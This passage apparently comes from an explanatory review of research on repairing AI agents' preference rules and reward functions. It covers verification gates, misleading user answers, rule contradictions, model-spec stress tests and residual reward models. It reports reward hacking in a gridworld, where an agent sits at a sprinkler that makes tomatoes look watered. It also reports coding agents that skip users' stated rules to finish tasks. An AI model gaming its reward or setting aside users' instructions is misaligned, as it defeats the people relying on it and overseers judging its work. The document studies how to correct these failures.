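| 10 out of 10 | Almost 0% | 0.1% | 3% | 11% |

A new list that is right 25% of the time does no better than picking at random from four options. It would almost never replace a list that scored 8 out of 10, but in 94% of cases it would replace one that scored 1 out of 10. The replacement would still be an improvement for the person, though on the AmbiK kitchen requests an empty list would do about twice as well.

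Ten decisions are too few to separate lists of similar quality. Suppose the old list is right 80% of the time and scored 8 out of 10. A new list that is right only 70% of the time would still score at least 8 in 38% of cases, while one as good as the old list would score below 8 in 32%. If the old list had scored 40 out of 50, the 70% list would match or beat it in only 8% of cases.

The independence assumption is unrealistic, because two lists that share eleven of their twelve rules will agree on most requests. A different assumption gives a similar answer. Suppose the new list gets one request in ten wrong that the old list gets right, and changes nothing else. The new list passes if the ten test requests include none of these, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With 30 test requests, the probability falls to 4%.

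A new list can pass the test more easily if the old list was unlucky. CLIPR usually investigates after an unusually poor batch and includes that batch in the test. If a list that is normally right 80% of the time scored 5 out of 10 by chance, and those ten decisions were the whole test, a new list that is right 70% of the time would replace it in 95% of cases. This applies only if the poor score was due to chance, because if the requests were hard, the new list would probably score poorly on them too.

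### What the gate misses

The gate gives each list a single score, so a bad edit can pass along with a good one. In the example with six drinks and four snacks, suppose the model corrects the drinks rule but garbles the one about fruit. The agent gets four more drinks right and two more snacks wrong, so its score rises from 4 to 6 and the new list passes. Testing each changed line separately would show that one edit helped and the other did harm. Ran and colleagues make the same criticism of SkillOpt, which also accepts or rejects edits using one score for a whole document. SkillOpt reached 75.1 on their storyboards, close to the best score SAGE reached without credit assignment.

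The gate accepts ties, so it accepts any change that affects none of the test requests. If the person hasn't asked for a snack since the last accepted change, the model could reverse the snack rule without affecting the score.

But accepting ties lets an agent keep a correction that won't improve the score until another rule is fixed too. Suppose a person wants water at 3 pm, and the agent has the rules "Always serve drinks hot" and "Serve caffeine after 2 pm". The agent brings hot coffee. After it corrects only the temperature rule, it brings iced coffee, which is still wrong. The score hasn't improved, so a gate that accepts only improvements would reject the correction.

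Even this gate sometimes rejects a correct repair, because two wrong rules can cancel each other out. Suppose the only drinks at 3 pm are hot herbal tea and iced coffee, and the person would take the herbal tea to avoid caffeine. An agent that gives priority to its wrong rule about hot drinks brings the herbal tea, which is right by accident. After correcting that rule, it wrongly brings the iced coffee. A few afternoons like this could make the repaired list score worse than the broken one. The published pseudocode doesn't keep the person's answer after a rejection, so the agent may have to ask again.

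The test can also fail to cover earlier repairs, because CLIPR clears its record of past decisions when it accepts a new list. Suppose the agent corrects its drinks rule from "hot" to "cold" on Monday and handles only snack requests on Tuesday. On Tuesday evening, the model rewrites the whole list to fix a snack rule and accidentally changes "cold" back to "hot". The gate tests the new list only on Tuesday's snack requests, so Monday's repair is lost without lowering the score.

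Programmers handle a similar problem with regression tests, which they keep after fixing a bug and rerun after every later change. An agent could likewise keep one or two decisions from each repair and include them in every later test. This would add little work, but the decisions would need to expire for people whose tastes change.

### When the user gives misleading answers

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested the gate with a simulated user who gave misleading answers. They compared CLIPR's accuracy with and without the gate, and counted how many of the proposed new lists the gate accepted. The revised paper and the first version give different results:

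| Dataset | Accepted, revised paper | Gain from the gate, revised paper | Accepted, first version | Gain from the gate, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiK | 2 of 14 | 0.060 | 0 of 22 | 0.047 |
| Housekeep | 5 of 13 | 0.018 | 1 of 32 | 0.016 |
| Mobile Manipulation | 1 of 6 | 0.111 | 1 of 6 | 0.042 |

A gain of 0.060 means accuracy was 6 percentage points higher with the gate than without it. The gate helped on every dataset in both versions, but it accepted a much larger share of lists in the revised paper (8 of 33) than in the first version (2 of 60). The two versions used different sets of models, and in the first version a human gave the misleading answers, so the cause of the increase isn't clear.

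In the revised paper, the gate accepted the largest share of new lists on Housekeep, the tidying task, and also helped least there. CLIPR's ordinary rules are right less than half the time on that task. One would expect this pattern from a gate that protects bad lists weakly, but the counts are too small to confirm it. If the true acceptance rate were the same on Housekeep and AmbiK, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

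Some of the accepted lists may also have been harmless, since a new list passes if it changes nothing that the test covers. All the answers were misleading, so these counts can't measure how often the gate rejects a good repair.

### Asking again instead of trusting one reply

CLIPR asks only one question per investigation, but the agent in *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) can ask follow-up questions when a reply is incomplete or doubtful. It repairs descriptions of problems in operations research, which uses mathematical models to plan activities such as production and deliveries. For example, a production planner might report a factory's normal capacity but forget to include scheduled overtime. A correct calculation from that description could recommend paying another company for work the factory could have done itself.

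The agent keeps a list of the facts it still needs. For each one, it records the evidence, who supplied it, and whether it is complete, partial or in conflict with something else. After each reply, the agent can ask again, finish the description, or pass the problem to a human. In one recorded case, the agent needed two replies to establish that a budget was $3,000, not $3,500.

One study tested an agent on 323 descriptions that it couldn't repair without more information. Each description was run under five conditions, in which a simulated user gave complete, partial or uncertain information, looked up the wrong record, or gave conflicting answers. The agent fully repaired between 88.85% and 91.64% of the descriptions, depending on the condition, with an average of 1.81 replies from the user. Unreliable replies made little difference when the agent could ask follow-up questions.

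This setting is easier than CLIPR's test with misleading answers because, in all five conditions, the simulated user could supply the right facts if the agent kept asking. CLIPR's misleading user was told never to reveal a true preference. She et al. also told the agent in advance which descriptions needed questions. The model that graded the repairs came from the same family as the one that made them.

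Their study also gives evidence that a rewrite can damage other parts of a description. The agent normally has instructions to preserve everything the user hasn't disputed. When the researchers removed these instructions, the agent recovered 99.42% of the missing facts, but only 84.00% of the 150 descriptions were fully right. It probably missed about two facts, yet 24 descriptions were faulty, so nearly all the faults must have come from losing or changing something else in the description.

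With the instructions, the agent got an average of 92.93% of the same descriptions fully right over five runs. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the results varied by several points between runs and the researchers tried the version without the instructions only once. Still, CLIPR runs the same risk every time it rewrites its whole list to change one line. An agent that edited only the disputed line would avoid most of that risk.

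### When the agent breaks a correct rule

Even perfectly rewritten rules help only if the agent follows them. Zhou and colleagues measured how often agents do so, using about two months of one person's corrections to coding agents. They built 19 coding tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent removed temporary files before finishing, and made the person's preferences available to six models in several ways.

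| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories of past corrections, retrieved by a memory system called Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions and checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

The agents still broke 45% of the preferences when every rule was in the prompt. Leaving out the irrelevant rules didn't help, so a long prompt wasn't the main problem. Zhou and colleagues found that agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to carry it out, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. The exact percentages may not apply to other people, because the researchers chose preferences that had caused this user repeated trouble.

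TellOnce turns rules into checks where it can. A language model drafts a check and three to nine example cases, some that follow the rule, some that break it and some it doesn't apply to. A separate model call labels the cases without access to the intended answers. TellOnce uses the check only if these labels match the intended answers and the check gives the right result on every case. It can then block a forbidden action or send work back for revision, up to three times per request.

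In a larger experiment with simulated users, these checks helped a lot on one set of tasks and little on another. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of requests on which an agent broke at least one preference. On ClawArena, which tests agents whose information keeps changing, GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 55.5% when it was given the relevant rules as text and 39.2% with the checks. The checks lowered the share by about 15 and 16 points for the two other models. On travel planning, where the agents already followed most rules, the checks lowered it by at most 2.7 points.

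Repair is also harder when an agent doesn't follow its own rules. Suppose an agent has correctly changed its rule to "Never serve caffeine after 2 pm" but still brings iced tea at 3 pm. The score shows a failure, so the model might rewrite a correct rule. The verification gate can fail a correct rule for the same reason, because it tests the rules and whether the model follows them together. An agent should therefore check whether the failed action followed the rule before editing anything. If it didn't, the agent can keep the rule but needs a check on its behaviour.

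TellOnce's tests show that a check matches its rule, but the rule may still be wrong about what the user wants. A model with the rule "Always serve drinks hot" may sometimes ignore it and bring the iced tea the person wanted. A strict check would prevent that, which is a reason to enforce a rule only after it has matched the person's past choices well.

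## When the rules contradict one another

A list of rules can be consistent and still be wrong about the user. Suppose a user wants cold drinks and no caffeine after 2 pm, but the agent has the negated rules "Always serve drinks hot" and "Serve caffeine after 2 pm". The agent can obey both by serving hot coffee at three o'clock, and bring the wrong drink every time. Rules can also conflict even though each one is true. For example, a person may like drinks that are cold, healthy and sweet, but have nothing in the kitchen that is all three.

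Some contradictions prove that a rule is wrong as written. At lunch, an agent cannot follow both "Always serve drinks cold" and "Always serve hot coffee with lunch", whatever is in the kitchen. But most contradictions depend on what is available, so the agent shouldn't treat every one as a mistake in the rules.

### Three rules that only clash together

Suppose the rules are "Serve cold drinks", "Serve healthy drinks" and "Serve sweet drinks", and the kitchen has three drinks:

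| Drink | Cold | Healthy | Sweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced green tea without sugar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cola | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hot fruit tea | No | Yes | Yes |

For any two of the rules, some drink satisfies both, but no drink satisfies all three. An agent that compared the rules two at a time would therefore miss the conflict. The three rules form a *minimal conflicting set*, meaning they cannot all hold, but removing any one of them ends the conflict. The smallest possible removal is therefore a single rule, and there are three options.

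Adding the rule "Serve fizzy drinks" creates a second minimal conflicting set, "healthy" and "fizzy", because only the cola is fizzy. The agent now has to remove at least one rule from each set. It can drop "healthy" alone, both "sweet" and "fizzy", or both "cold" and "fizzy". Dropping "healthy" is the smallest change, but it is the worst one for someone on a diet.

Logic can be used to find these sets, but not to choose which rule to drop, because it shows only which combinations are possible, not how much the person would mind losing each rule. The clash may also be temporary. If someone buys a cold, unsweetened fruit smoothie, all three original rules can hold again, so the agent should set a rule aside for one request and keep it on the list.

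An agent can also hide a conflict by leaving a preference out. In one of Hyk and Saisubramanian's examples, a user on a diet says they like sweets and would prefer options that are both sweet and healthy when possible. The resulting rule is "Always prioritize healthy food options over indulgent/unhealthy alternatives". The rule leaves out sweetness, which avoids the conflict but gives the agent no reason to choose a ripe mango over celery.

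### Asking the user what to give up

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, built a travel planner that settles conflicts by asking the user. A language model turns the request into constraints written in code, and a program called a solver searches for a plan that satisfies them. Given enough time, the solver either finds a plan or, if none exists, returns a group of constraints that cannot all hold, known as an unsatisfiable core.

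In one example, no flight connects St. Petersburg and Rockford. The language model looks up where the traveller could fly instead and suggests another destination. The user can accept, refuse, or say what they would rather change. The model then edits the code and the solver runs again.

Hao and colleagues tested this on 39 impossible requests for trips in Christmas week 2023, 27 of which had more than one problem, and on 12 impossible requests adapted from TravelPlanner, a public test. One simulated user accepted every suggestion, and each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the airline. The table gives the share of requests for which the planner found a workable plan within ten rounds, averaged over the simulated users.

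| Version | Christmas trips | TravelPlanner |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| User can only agree or disagree | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| Model doesn't see which constraints clash | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| No solver, one round of suggestions | 25.2% | 25.0% |

With 20 rounds, the full system reached 81.6% and 91.7%. The benefit of letting users explain is a little smaller than it looks in the table, because the agree-or-disagree averages leave out the user who accepts everything. Without that user, the full system averages 76.4% on the Christmas trips, about 6 points above the agree-or-disagree average.

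These scores count any plan that works and respects the one thing the user refuses to change. They don't show whether the user gave up what mattered least to them. For example, the user who accepts everything could end up with a cheaper trip to a city they never wanted to visit.

*GUIDE* asks a narrower question when an option breaks a rule the user stated but ranks highly on everything else the system has learned: is the rule absolute or only a tendency, and where is its limit? Absolute rules then exclude any option that breaks them, while tendencies only lower its score. For a household agent, this would separate a nut allergy from a liking for sweet drinks. The published tests, all with simulated investors, don't measure how much this question helps.

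Asking works well for a trip somebody books once a year. For drinks, the agent would do better to ask once and store the answer as an order of priority, such as healthy first, then cold, then sweet. It can narrow the available drinks one preference at a time, skipping any preference that would leave nothing to serve.

### Working out what matters least

People often reveal their priorities without being asked directly. In *AWARE-US*, Kurmaz (2026) tested whether language models can infer these priorities when someone asks for a car that doesn't exist. Each request specified a make, body style, transmission and type of drive, plus two or four further requirements, such as a maximum price or a minimum fuel economy. Hidden weights determined how much each further requirement mattered. GPT-5 wrote a short description of a person whose motives fit those weights, and a simulated user answered the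 agent's questions in character. The agent then had to drop the requirement with the lowest weight.

Kurmaz tried three ways of estimating each requirement's importance. The agent could score each one from the user's answer about it, score them all together after reading the whole conversation, or compare them two at a time. One baseline imitated Hao and colleagues' solver, without asking the user which change they would accept. Another dropped whichever requirement left the fewest matching cars.

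The most informative cases have four further requirements, any one of which the agent could drop to get a match. This table shows how often each method dropped the right one in 40 such cases:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver-style baseline | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fewest matching cars | 12.5% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Comparing requirements in pairs | 12.5% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
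| Scoring after the whole conversation | 40.0% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Scoring from each answer | 55.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% |

(Kurmaz numbers the settings differently in the design and the results, but the agents here found close to four requirements on average, which identifies the setting.)

Choosing at random would be right 25% of the time, so many of these results are worse than chance. One reason is that agents sometimes missed a requirement during the conversation, so they found a car that met all the requirements they knew about and didn't drop any. This happened in 45% of cases when Llama compared requirements in pairs.

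In another 41 cases, only one of the four removals produced a match. The solver-style baseline always recommended a car, but it dropped the right requirement in at most 15% of cases. This result reveals less about preferences, because an agent could find the right requirement by removing each one in turn and checking for a match. Much of the low score probably comes from misreading the requirements or dropping more than one.

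Training helped somewhat. After Kurmaz trained Qwen3-8B on most of the cases, the model dropped the right requirement 56% of the time with whole-conversation scoring, up from 40%, and 52% of the time with per-answer scoring, up from 44%. These are gains of four and two cases out of about 25 test cases. All three models are small, and the larger models behind current assistants may do better.

### Counting the evidence for each rule

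An agent can also learn priorities from what people choose. An older method, from Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, keeps two counts for each rule: α for evidence in favour and β for evidence against. These are the parameters of a Beta distribution, which describes the agent's uncertainty about a probability. The agent's belief in the rule is the mean of that distribution:

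belief = α ÷ (α + β)

Appelgren and Lascarides used these counts to learn rules, but the counts could also help settle a clash between rules. Suppose the person chooses ten times from the three drinks above, taking iced green tea six times, hot fruit tea three times and cola once. Those choices fit "healthy" nine times, "cold" seven times and "sweet" four times. If every count starts at 1, the beliefs are 10/12, 8/12 and 5/12, or 83%, 67% and 42%. When the three rules cannot all hold, the agent should give up sweetness.

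The counts record how often a rule holds, which isn't always how much it matters. The belief in a rule against nuts that has come up only twice would be 3/4, or 75%, lower than the 83% for "healthy". An agent that dropped the rule with less support could serve nuts to someone with an allergy. *GUIDE* partly avoids this by treating a rule as absolute if the user says it is. If the user's choices keep breaking an absolute rule, the system stops treating it as absolute, so one misunderstood answer can't exclude good options forever.

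### When the clash is really a missing condition

The person in the last example chose a hot drink three times out of ten. This could mean that they care only moderately about temperature. But suppose all three hot drinks came in the evening and all seven cold ones came earlier. The 67% belief in "Serve cold drinks" then blurs together two habits that never vary, and the agent should write:

"Serve drinks hot in the evening and cold at other times."

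If the time of day made no difference, there would be a 1 in 120 chance that the three hot drinks fell on exactly the three evening requests. The match is fairly strong evidence if the agent had this one condition in mind beforehand, but weaker if it searched for a pattern. If it had tried 20 unrelated conditions that each picked out three of the ten requests, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one matched the hot drinks by luck. The agent could quickly settle the matter by asking, "Do you prefer hot drinks in the evening?"

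Corrections often leave the condition unstated. In Appelgren and Lascarides' experiments, an agent acts on coloured shapes and a simulated teacher comments. If the teacher says "no, do it quickly" about a red square, the reason could be the colour, the shape or both, so the agent adds one to α for each of the three possible rules. If it later acts slowly on something red and hears "yes", it adds one to β for the rule that red things need quick handling. When it isn't sure the object is red, it adds its estimated probability that the object is red instead of one.

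This kitchen example uses the same method, with every count starting at 1. On a rainy evening, the person refuses iced tea and asks for something hot. On a rainy afternoon, they happily accept a cold drink. On a dry evening, they ask for a hot drink.

| Possible rule | After the rainy evening | After the rainy afternoon | After the dry evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot in the evening | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) | 3/4 (75%) |
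| Hot when it rains | 2/3 (67%) | 2/4 (50%) | 2/4 (50%) |
| Hot on rainy evenings | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |

The rule about rainy evenings has no evidence against it, but it doesn't explain the hot drink on the dry evening. "Hot in the evening" explains all three choices. The cold drink that the user accepted without complaint narrowed the possibilities as much as either request for a hot one.

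Appelgren and Lascarides found that approval was useful in their experiments too. When the teacher left the condition out of half the rules, their agent needed an average of 11 corrections over 100 situations. A version that learned nothing from "yes" needed 13, one that learned only from "yes" and "no" needed 16, and one that acted at random needed 31. Each experiment had five trials, and the difference between 11 and 13 is small compared with the variation between trials.

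The agent can tell a missing condition from a priority by checking whether the person's choice changes with the situation. If the person gives up sweetness for another preference at every hour, that other preference has priority. But someone who wants cold drinks by day and hot ones at night has two rules that never apply at the same time, so an agent that ranked one above the other would be wrong for part of every day.

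### What language models do by themselves

Many assistants put the user's remarks into the prompt and leave the language model to resolve any conflict, without a solver or counts. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of this approach using PrefEval, a benchmark of 3,000 pairs of preferences and questions. For example, a user might say they don't like jazz, talk about other things, and later ask what to do in New Orleans. After ten turns of conversation, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time. Adding a one-sentence reminder raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on restaurant questions from 7% to 91%.

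For five topics, Zhao and colleagues also inserted a conflicting preference earlier in a 100-turn conversation and measured how often the model followed the later one. Models followed it more often when the earlier preference conflicted with it than when the earlier preference was unrelated or absent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated talk about preferences draws the model's attention to them.

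This is encouraging for repair, since a correction comes after the mistake. But the test doesn't show that models notice a contradiction. A model that simply obeyed the latest remark would get a perfect score, and it would also offer cola to someone who mentioned a diet in the morning and a sweet tooth in the afternoon.

More recent evidence is less encouraging, though none of it repeats this test with current models. The models that Chao and colleagues tested often failed to adjust when a later remark implicitly undermined an earlier one. Kurmaz's small models often discarded the wrong information even though the conflict was pointed out to them.

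*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) proposes training a single model to follow contradictory preferences, depending on the values the user specifies. That could make a model better at following either preference, but the agent would still need to determine which one applies.

Such behaviour is difficult to score because a conflict can have more than one reasonable response. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a benchmark that allows for this when preferences are uncertain. Each of the benchmark's 25,006 conversation turns has two acceptable replies and two that are flawed, for example by excessive personalization. A test of conflicting preferences could similarly accept either a question to the user or a sensible compromise.

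### Contradictions in the rules developers write

AI developers face the same problem when they write a model specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for contradictions by writing requests that force a choice between two good principles. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will cut costs by 50%, with no caveats, for a board meeting in half an hour. The search had four steps:

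1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations.
2. Three language models wrote a request for each pair, along with versions slanted towards one value or the other. This produced over 410,000 usable requests, from which they selected a varied set of about 300,000.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it).
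4. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement.

The models differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests. To see whether these differences indicated faults in the rules, Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (one of the five) voted on whether each answer complied, and the researchers counted ambiguous verdicts as failures. They sampled 1,000 requests from each group.

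| Requests | At least one model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All generated requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| All twelve models disagree strongly | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI's models disagree strongly | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Cases where all five models fail are the most revealing, because if their answers are quite different and none complies, there may be no compliant answer. Zhang and colleagues found such cases where the specification tells models both to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid helping with dangerous requests. If a question could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, a model breaks one of these principles whether it answers or refuses.

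Failure by all five models doesn't prove that the two principles contradict each other, because a sixth answer might satisfy both. The judges also often disagreed. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. Since the researchers designed every request to create a conflict, the figures don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use.

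A household agent could run a similar check before it serves its first drink. A list of twelve rules has 66 pairs. For each pair, a language model could write a request that tests both rules, answer it several times, and ask the user about the pair if its choices vary. Like Zhang and colleagues' search, this would miss a conflict that appears only when three rules combine, such as cold, healthy and sweet. Testing every group of three would add 220 combinations.

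## Correcting a wrong reward function

An agent that adds up points never gets stuck between contradictory rules. Suppose it gives a drink 2 points for being cold, 3 for being healthy and 1 for being sweet. Unsweetened iced tea then scores 5, hot fruit tea 4 and cola 3, so the agent serves the iced tea. The agent tries to maximise this score, which researchers call a *reward function*. A reward function can still misrepresent the user's preferences. If it mistakenly gave cold drinks −2 points instead of 2, the agent would serve the hot fruit tea.

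In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives scores from a reward function, and changes its behaviour to earn higher scores. A simulated robot arm can learn to press a button this way over hundreds of thousands of small movements. Nobody could write a sentence about each movement, so the designer writes a formula, such as one that gives points for bringing the hand closer to the button. Correcting a wrong formula means changing numbers instead of words, usually based on a long series of comparisons.

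### Learning a score from comparisons

Few people can say how many points a movement deserves, but most can watch two short clips and pick the better one. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns the clips' total scores, R_A and R_B, into a probability for that choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) ÷ [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 95% if A is three points ahead.

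Suppose a robot serves a cold drink in clip A and a hot one in clip B. A wrong reward function scores A at 1 and B at 3, so the predicted chance that the person picks A is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2)), or 12%. The person picks A. The training program measures its error as −log P, where P is the predicted chance of the person's choice, so the error is 2.13. The program then adjusts the scores to reduce this error. If A rises to 2.5 and B falls to 1.5, the predicted chance becomes 73% and the error drops to 0.31.

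A comparison pushes harder on the scores when the agent is more confident in its mistake. The push on the difference between the scores is 1 − P, which is 0.88 before this adjustment and 0.27 after it. Comparisons also usually arrive on a fixed schedule, so even a confidently wrong agent keeps getting them.

### Adding a correction to a fixed score

One way to repair a reward function is to train it further on comparisons. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Residual Reward Models* with a reward function learned from demonstrations of a simulated arm pressing a button. The arm's success rate levelled off at 20%. When training switched from demonstrations to comparisons, the signal that adjusts the reward function fell almost to zero, so the reward function stopped improving.

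Their *residual reward model* leaves the old reward function alone and learns a second one to add to it:

total reward = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

Here *s* is the situation, such as the positions of the hand and the button, and *a* is the action. The *prior reward*, r⁰, is a fixed score set before training. (It isn't a set of probabilities, unlike the priors discussed so far.) The correction, r′, is a neural network trained on comparisons, and its inputs are the situation, the action and the prior reward's value. With the same demonstration-based reward as its prior, the arm reached 100%. The method takes the prior reward as given and adds a correction to it, whereas *inverse reward design* treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer meant.

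Cao and colleagues also used priors written by hand and by GPT-5. One of GPT-5's formulas, for a simulated walker, looked sensible but gave too much reward for standing still. It added up points for speed, upright posture and height, so a walker that stood still could get half the maximum score, compared with a sixth under the task's true score. The correction had to cancel this incentive before the walker could learn to walk, and learning was slower than with a simple score for staying upright.

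### Starting from a reversed score

In the test closest to CLIPR's negated rules, Cao and colleagues deliberately reversed a prior. Their normal hand-written prior subtracts points for the distances between the hand and the object and between the object and its goal. The reversed version adds points for those distances, so the arm scores higher by staying away from the button.

A program that knew the true score made the comparisons. Under the standard schedule, it judged 50 pairs of clips after every 5,000 steps of practice, up to 5,000 pairs in all. Each clip was 50 steps long. The tests in this table used two tasks, pressing a button and unlocking a door:

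| Prior reward | Correction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | At most 60% |
| Normal, even if it covers only part of the task | Learned | 100% |
| Reversed | None | The arm couldn't learn the task |
| Reversed | Learned | 100% |

Cao and colleagues don't name the task on which the reversed prior reached 100%, but it was probably button pressing, since they present door unlocking as an additional case. The arm with the reversed prior ended up doing as well as one with a normal prior, so by the measure applied to CLIPR, it closed the whole gap.

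The learning curves show that the total reward came mainly from the reversed prior for the first 30,000 steps. Within 50,000 steps, or about 500 comparisons on the standard schedule, the model picked the clip with the higher true score nearly 100% of the time. The correction then outweighed the prior, and the arm learned to approach the button even though the prior penalized it for doing so.

Cao and colleagues ran the door task ten times, for a million steps each. The correction again reduced the influence of the reversed prior reward, but the arm learned more slowly than with PEBBLE, a method that learns from comparisons without any prior reward. A designer who knew the prior reward was unreliable would have done better to delete it.

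PEBBLE begins with a period of free exploration, which the residual model skips because it relies on the prior for early guidance. When Cao and colleagues set the prior to zero everywhere, their model also started more slowly than PEBBLE. Part of the delay on the door task may therefore come from skipping this exploration.

### Why a reversed score can be easier to repair than reversed text

Because the correction receives the prior's value as an input, it can learn that movements the prior scores lower are better. If the normal score for a movement is *p*, the reversed prior gives −*p*, and a correction of 2*p* brings the total back to *p*. The same formula works for every movement, so a comparison about one part of the task helps with all the others. Similarly, discovering that a whole interview came out backwards makes it possible to correct all the resulting rules at once.

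Reversed written rules are harder to correct than the reward function −*p*, which has exactly one opposite. A written rule can have several opposites, and the agent has to reword each line separately. Hyk and Saisubramanian's CLIPR also accepts or rejects each new list of rules as a whole, whereas a reward function can improve a little with every comparison.

This shortcut may not explain the arm's recovery, though. Cao and colleagues report that their model also coped well with a random prior, which contains no information about the task. The comparisons must have been enough to teach the task then, and they may also account for most of the recovery from the reversed prior. Hiding the prior's value from the correction would help settle this, but the published tests only remove the correction or change the prior.

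The "lower is better" shortcut also works only if the score is mostly reversed. Suppose the part of the score about the hand has the wrong sign, but the part about the object is right. A low total could then mean that the hand is close to the object, which is good, or that the object is far from its goal, which is bad. The shortcut fails here, and the correction has to learn from the positions which part is wrong.

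### What a bounded correction cannot undo

The correction network can only produce values between −1 and 1 at each step. This prevents a few bad comparisons from overriding a good prior, but it also limits how large an error the model can correct.

Suppose a reversed prior scores the worst movement *R* points above the best one. The strongest possible correction subtracts 1 point from the worst movement and adds 1 point to the best, so the best movement then leads by 2 − *R* points.

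| Lead of the worst movement in the prior | After the strongest correction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Best movement leads by 1.5 |
| 1 | Best movement leads by 1 |
| 1.5 | Best movement leads by 0.5 |
| 2 | Tie |
| 3 | Worst movement still leads by 1 |

Feedback can fully reverse a lead of up to 1 point. If the lead is between 1 and 2 points, feedback can still put the two movements in the right order, but the difference between them shrinks. Beyond 2 points, no amount of feedback can correct the order, much as an agent can't learn the truth if its hypothesis space leaves it out.

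The hand-written priors for the arm avoided this problem because their values were at most about 1. For larger priors, the appendix describes a safeguard that divides the score by its standard deviation when the standard deviation exceeds 1. This isn't always enough. If a glitch gives an agent 10 points on 1% of its steps and it gets 0 on the rest, the standard deviation is 0.995, so the safeguard does nothing. After the strongest correction, the glitch is still worth 9 points and everything else 1.

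If the agent exploits the glitch on half its steps, the standard deviation rises to 5 and the glitch's value falls to 2 points. The strongest correction can then make the glitch worth the same as ordinary behaviour, but not less. The same limit applies to any prior with just two values that start more than 2 points apart, because dividing by the standard deviation never brings them closer than 2.

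Unlike the appendix, the main text of *Residual Reward Models* gives a formula that rescales every prior to a standard deviation of about 1. Under that formula, a reversed prior could easily have values 3 or 4 points apart, which would make the arm's full recovery harder to explain than it is under the appendix's formula.

### Choosing comparisons that expose the error

A reward function can also fail because an agent finds a way to score well that its designer never wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, studied one such case in a small grid world where an agent should water tomatoes. One square holds a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The faulty reward function counts the tomatoes that look watered, so the agent goes to the sprinkler and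 stays there.

The residual reward model did badly here, even after many comparisons. The comparisons were between the agent's own runs, which all headed for the sprinkler. The simulated person preferred runs that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the model raised the scores of the few squares on those routes. The agent then had even less reason to visit the tomatoes elsewhere.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the method worked on robot arms because the priors there already led to useful progress. That can't fully explain the result, because the arm also recovered from the reversed prior, which drove it away from its target. The arm's clips may have varied more in what mattered, since some would end nearer the button than others, whereas runs that all end at the sprinkler contain no evidence about tomatoes in the far half of the grid.

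Their own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), also adds a learned correction to the old score, but it chooses its comparisons differently. In each round, it trains an agent on the current score and compares that agent's runs with runs from a *reference policy*, a simple strategy supplied in advance. In the tomato world, the reference policy waters only a few tomatoes, which is far from ideal but enough for the comparison to reveal the problem with the sprinkler.

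PBRR also restricts how the correction may explain a comparison:

1. If the original score already ranked the two runs correctly, the correction should stay near zero on both.
2. If it ranked them wrongly, the correction should stay near zero on the preferred run, so that most of the change lowers the score of the rejected one.

Both restrictions are penalties added to the usual Bradley–Terry error, and they weaken as the method collects more correctly ranked pairs. They suit reward functions that score bad behaviour too highly.

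This kitchen example adapts one of their proofs. An agent scores coffee at 10, iced tea at 8 and water at 5. The person likes iced tea best, then water, then coffee, and the reference policy always serves water. The agent serves coffee, and the person says they would prefer water. PBRR lowers coffee to, say, 4. Iced tea now has the highest score, so the agent has found the right drink after one comparison. If PBRR had raised water to 11 instead, the agent would have copied the reference policy and never tried the tea. With *n* drinks, an agent that compared random pairs would need *n*/2 comparisons on average to reach one that involved coffee.

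The strategy can also stop too early. Suppose the kitchen has orange juice. The agent scores it at 9, and the person likes it more than water but less than iced tea. Once the agent stops serving coffee, it serves juice. The person prefers juice to water, which matches the scores, so PBRR makes no further repairs and the person never gets the tea.

### What reward repair guarantees and achieves

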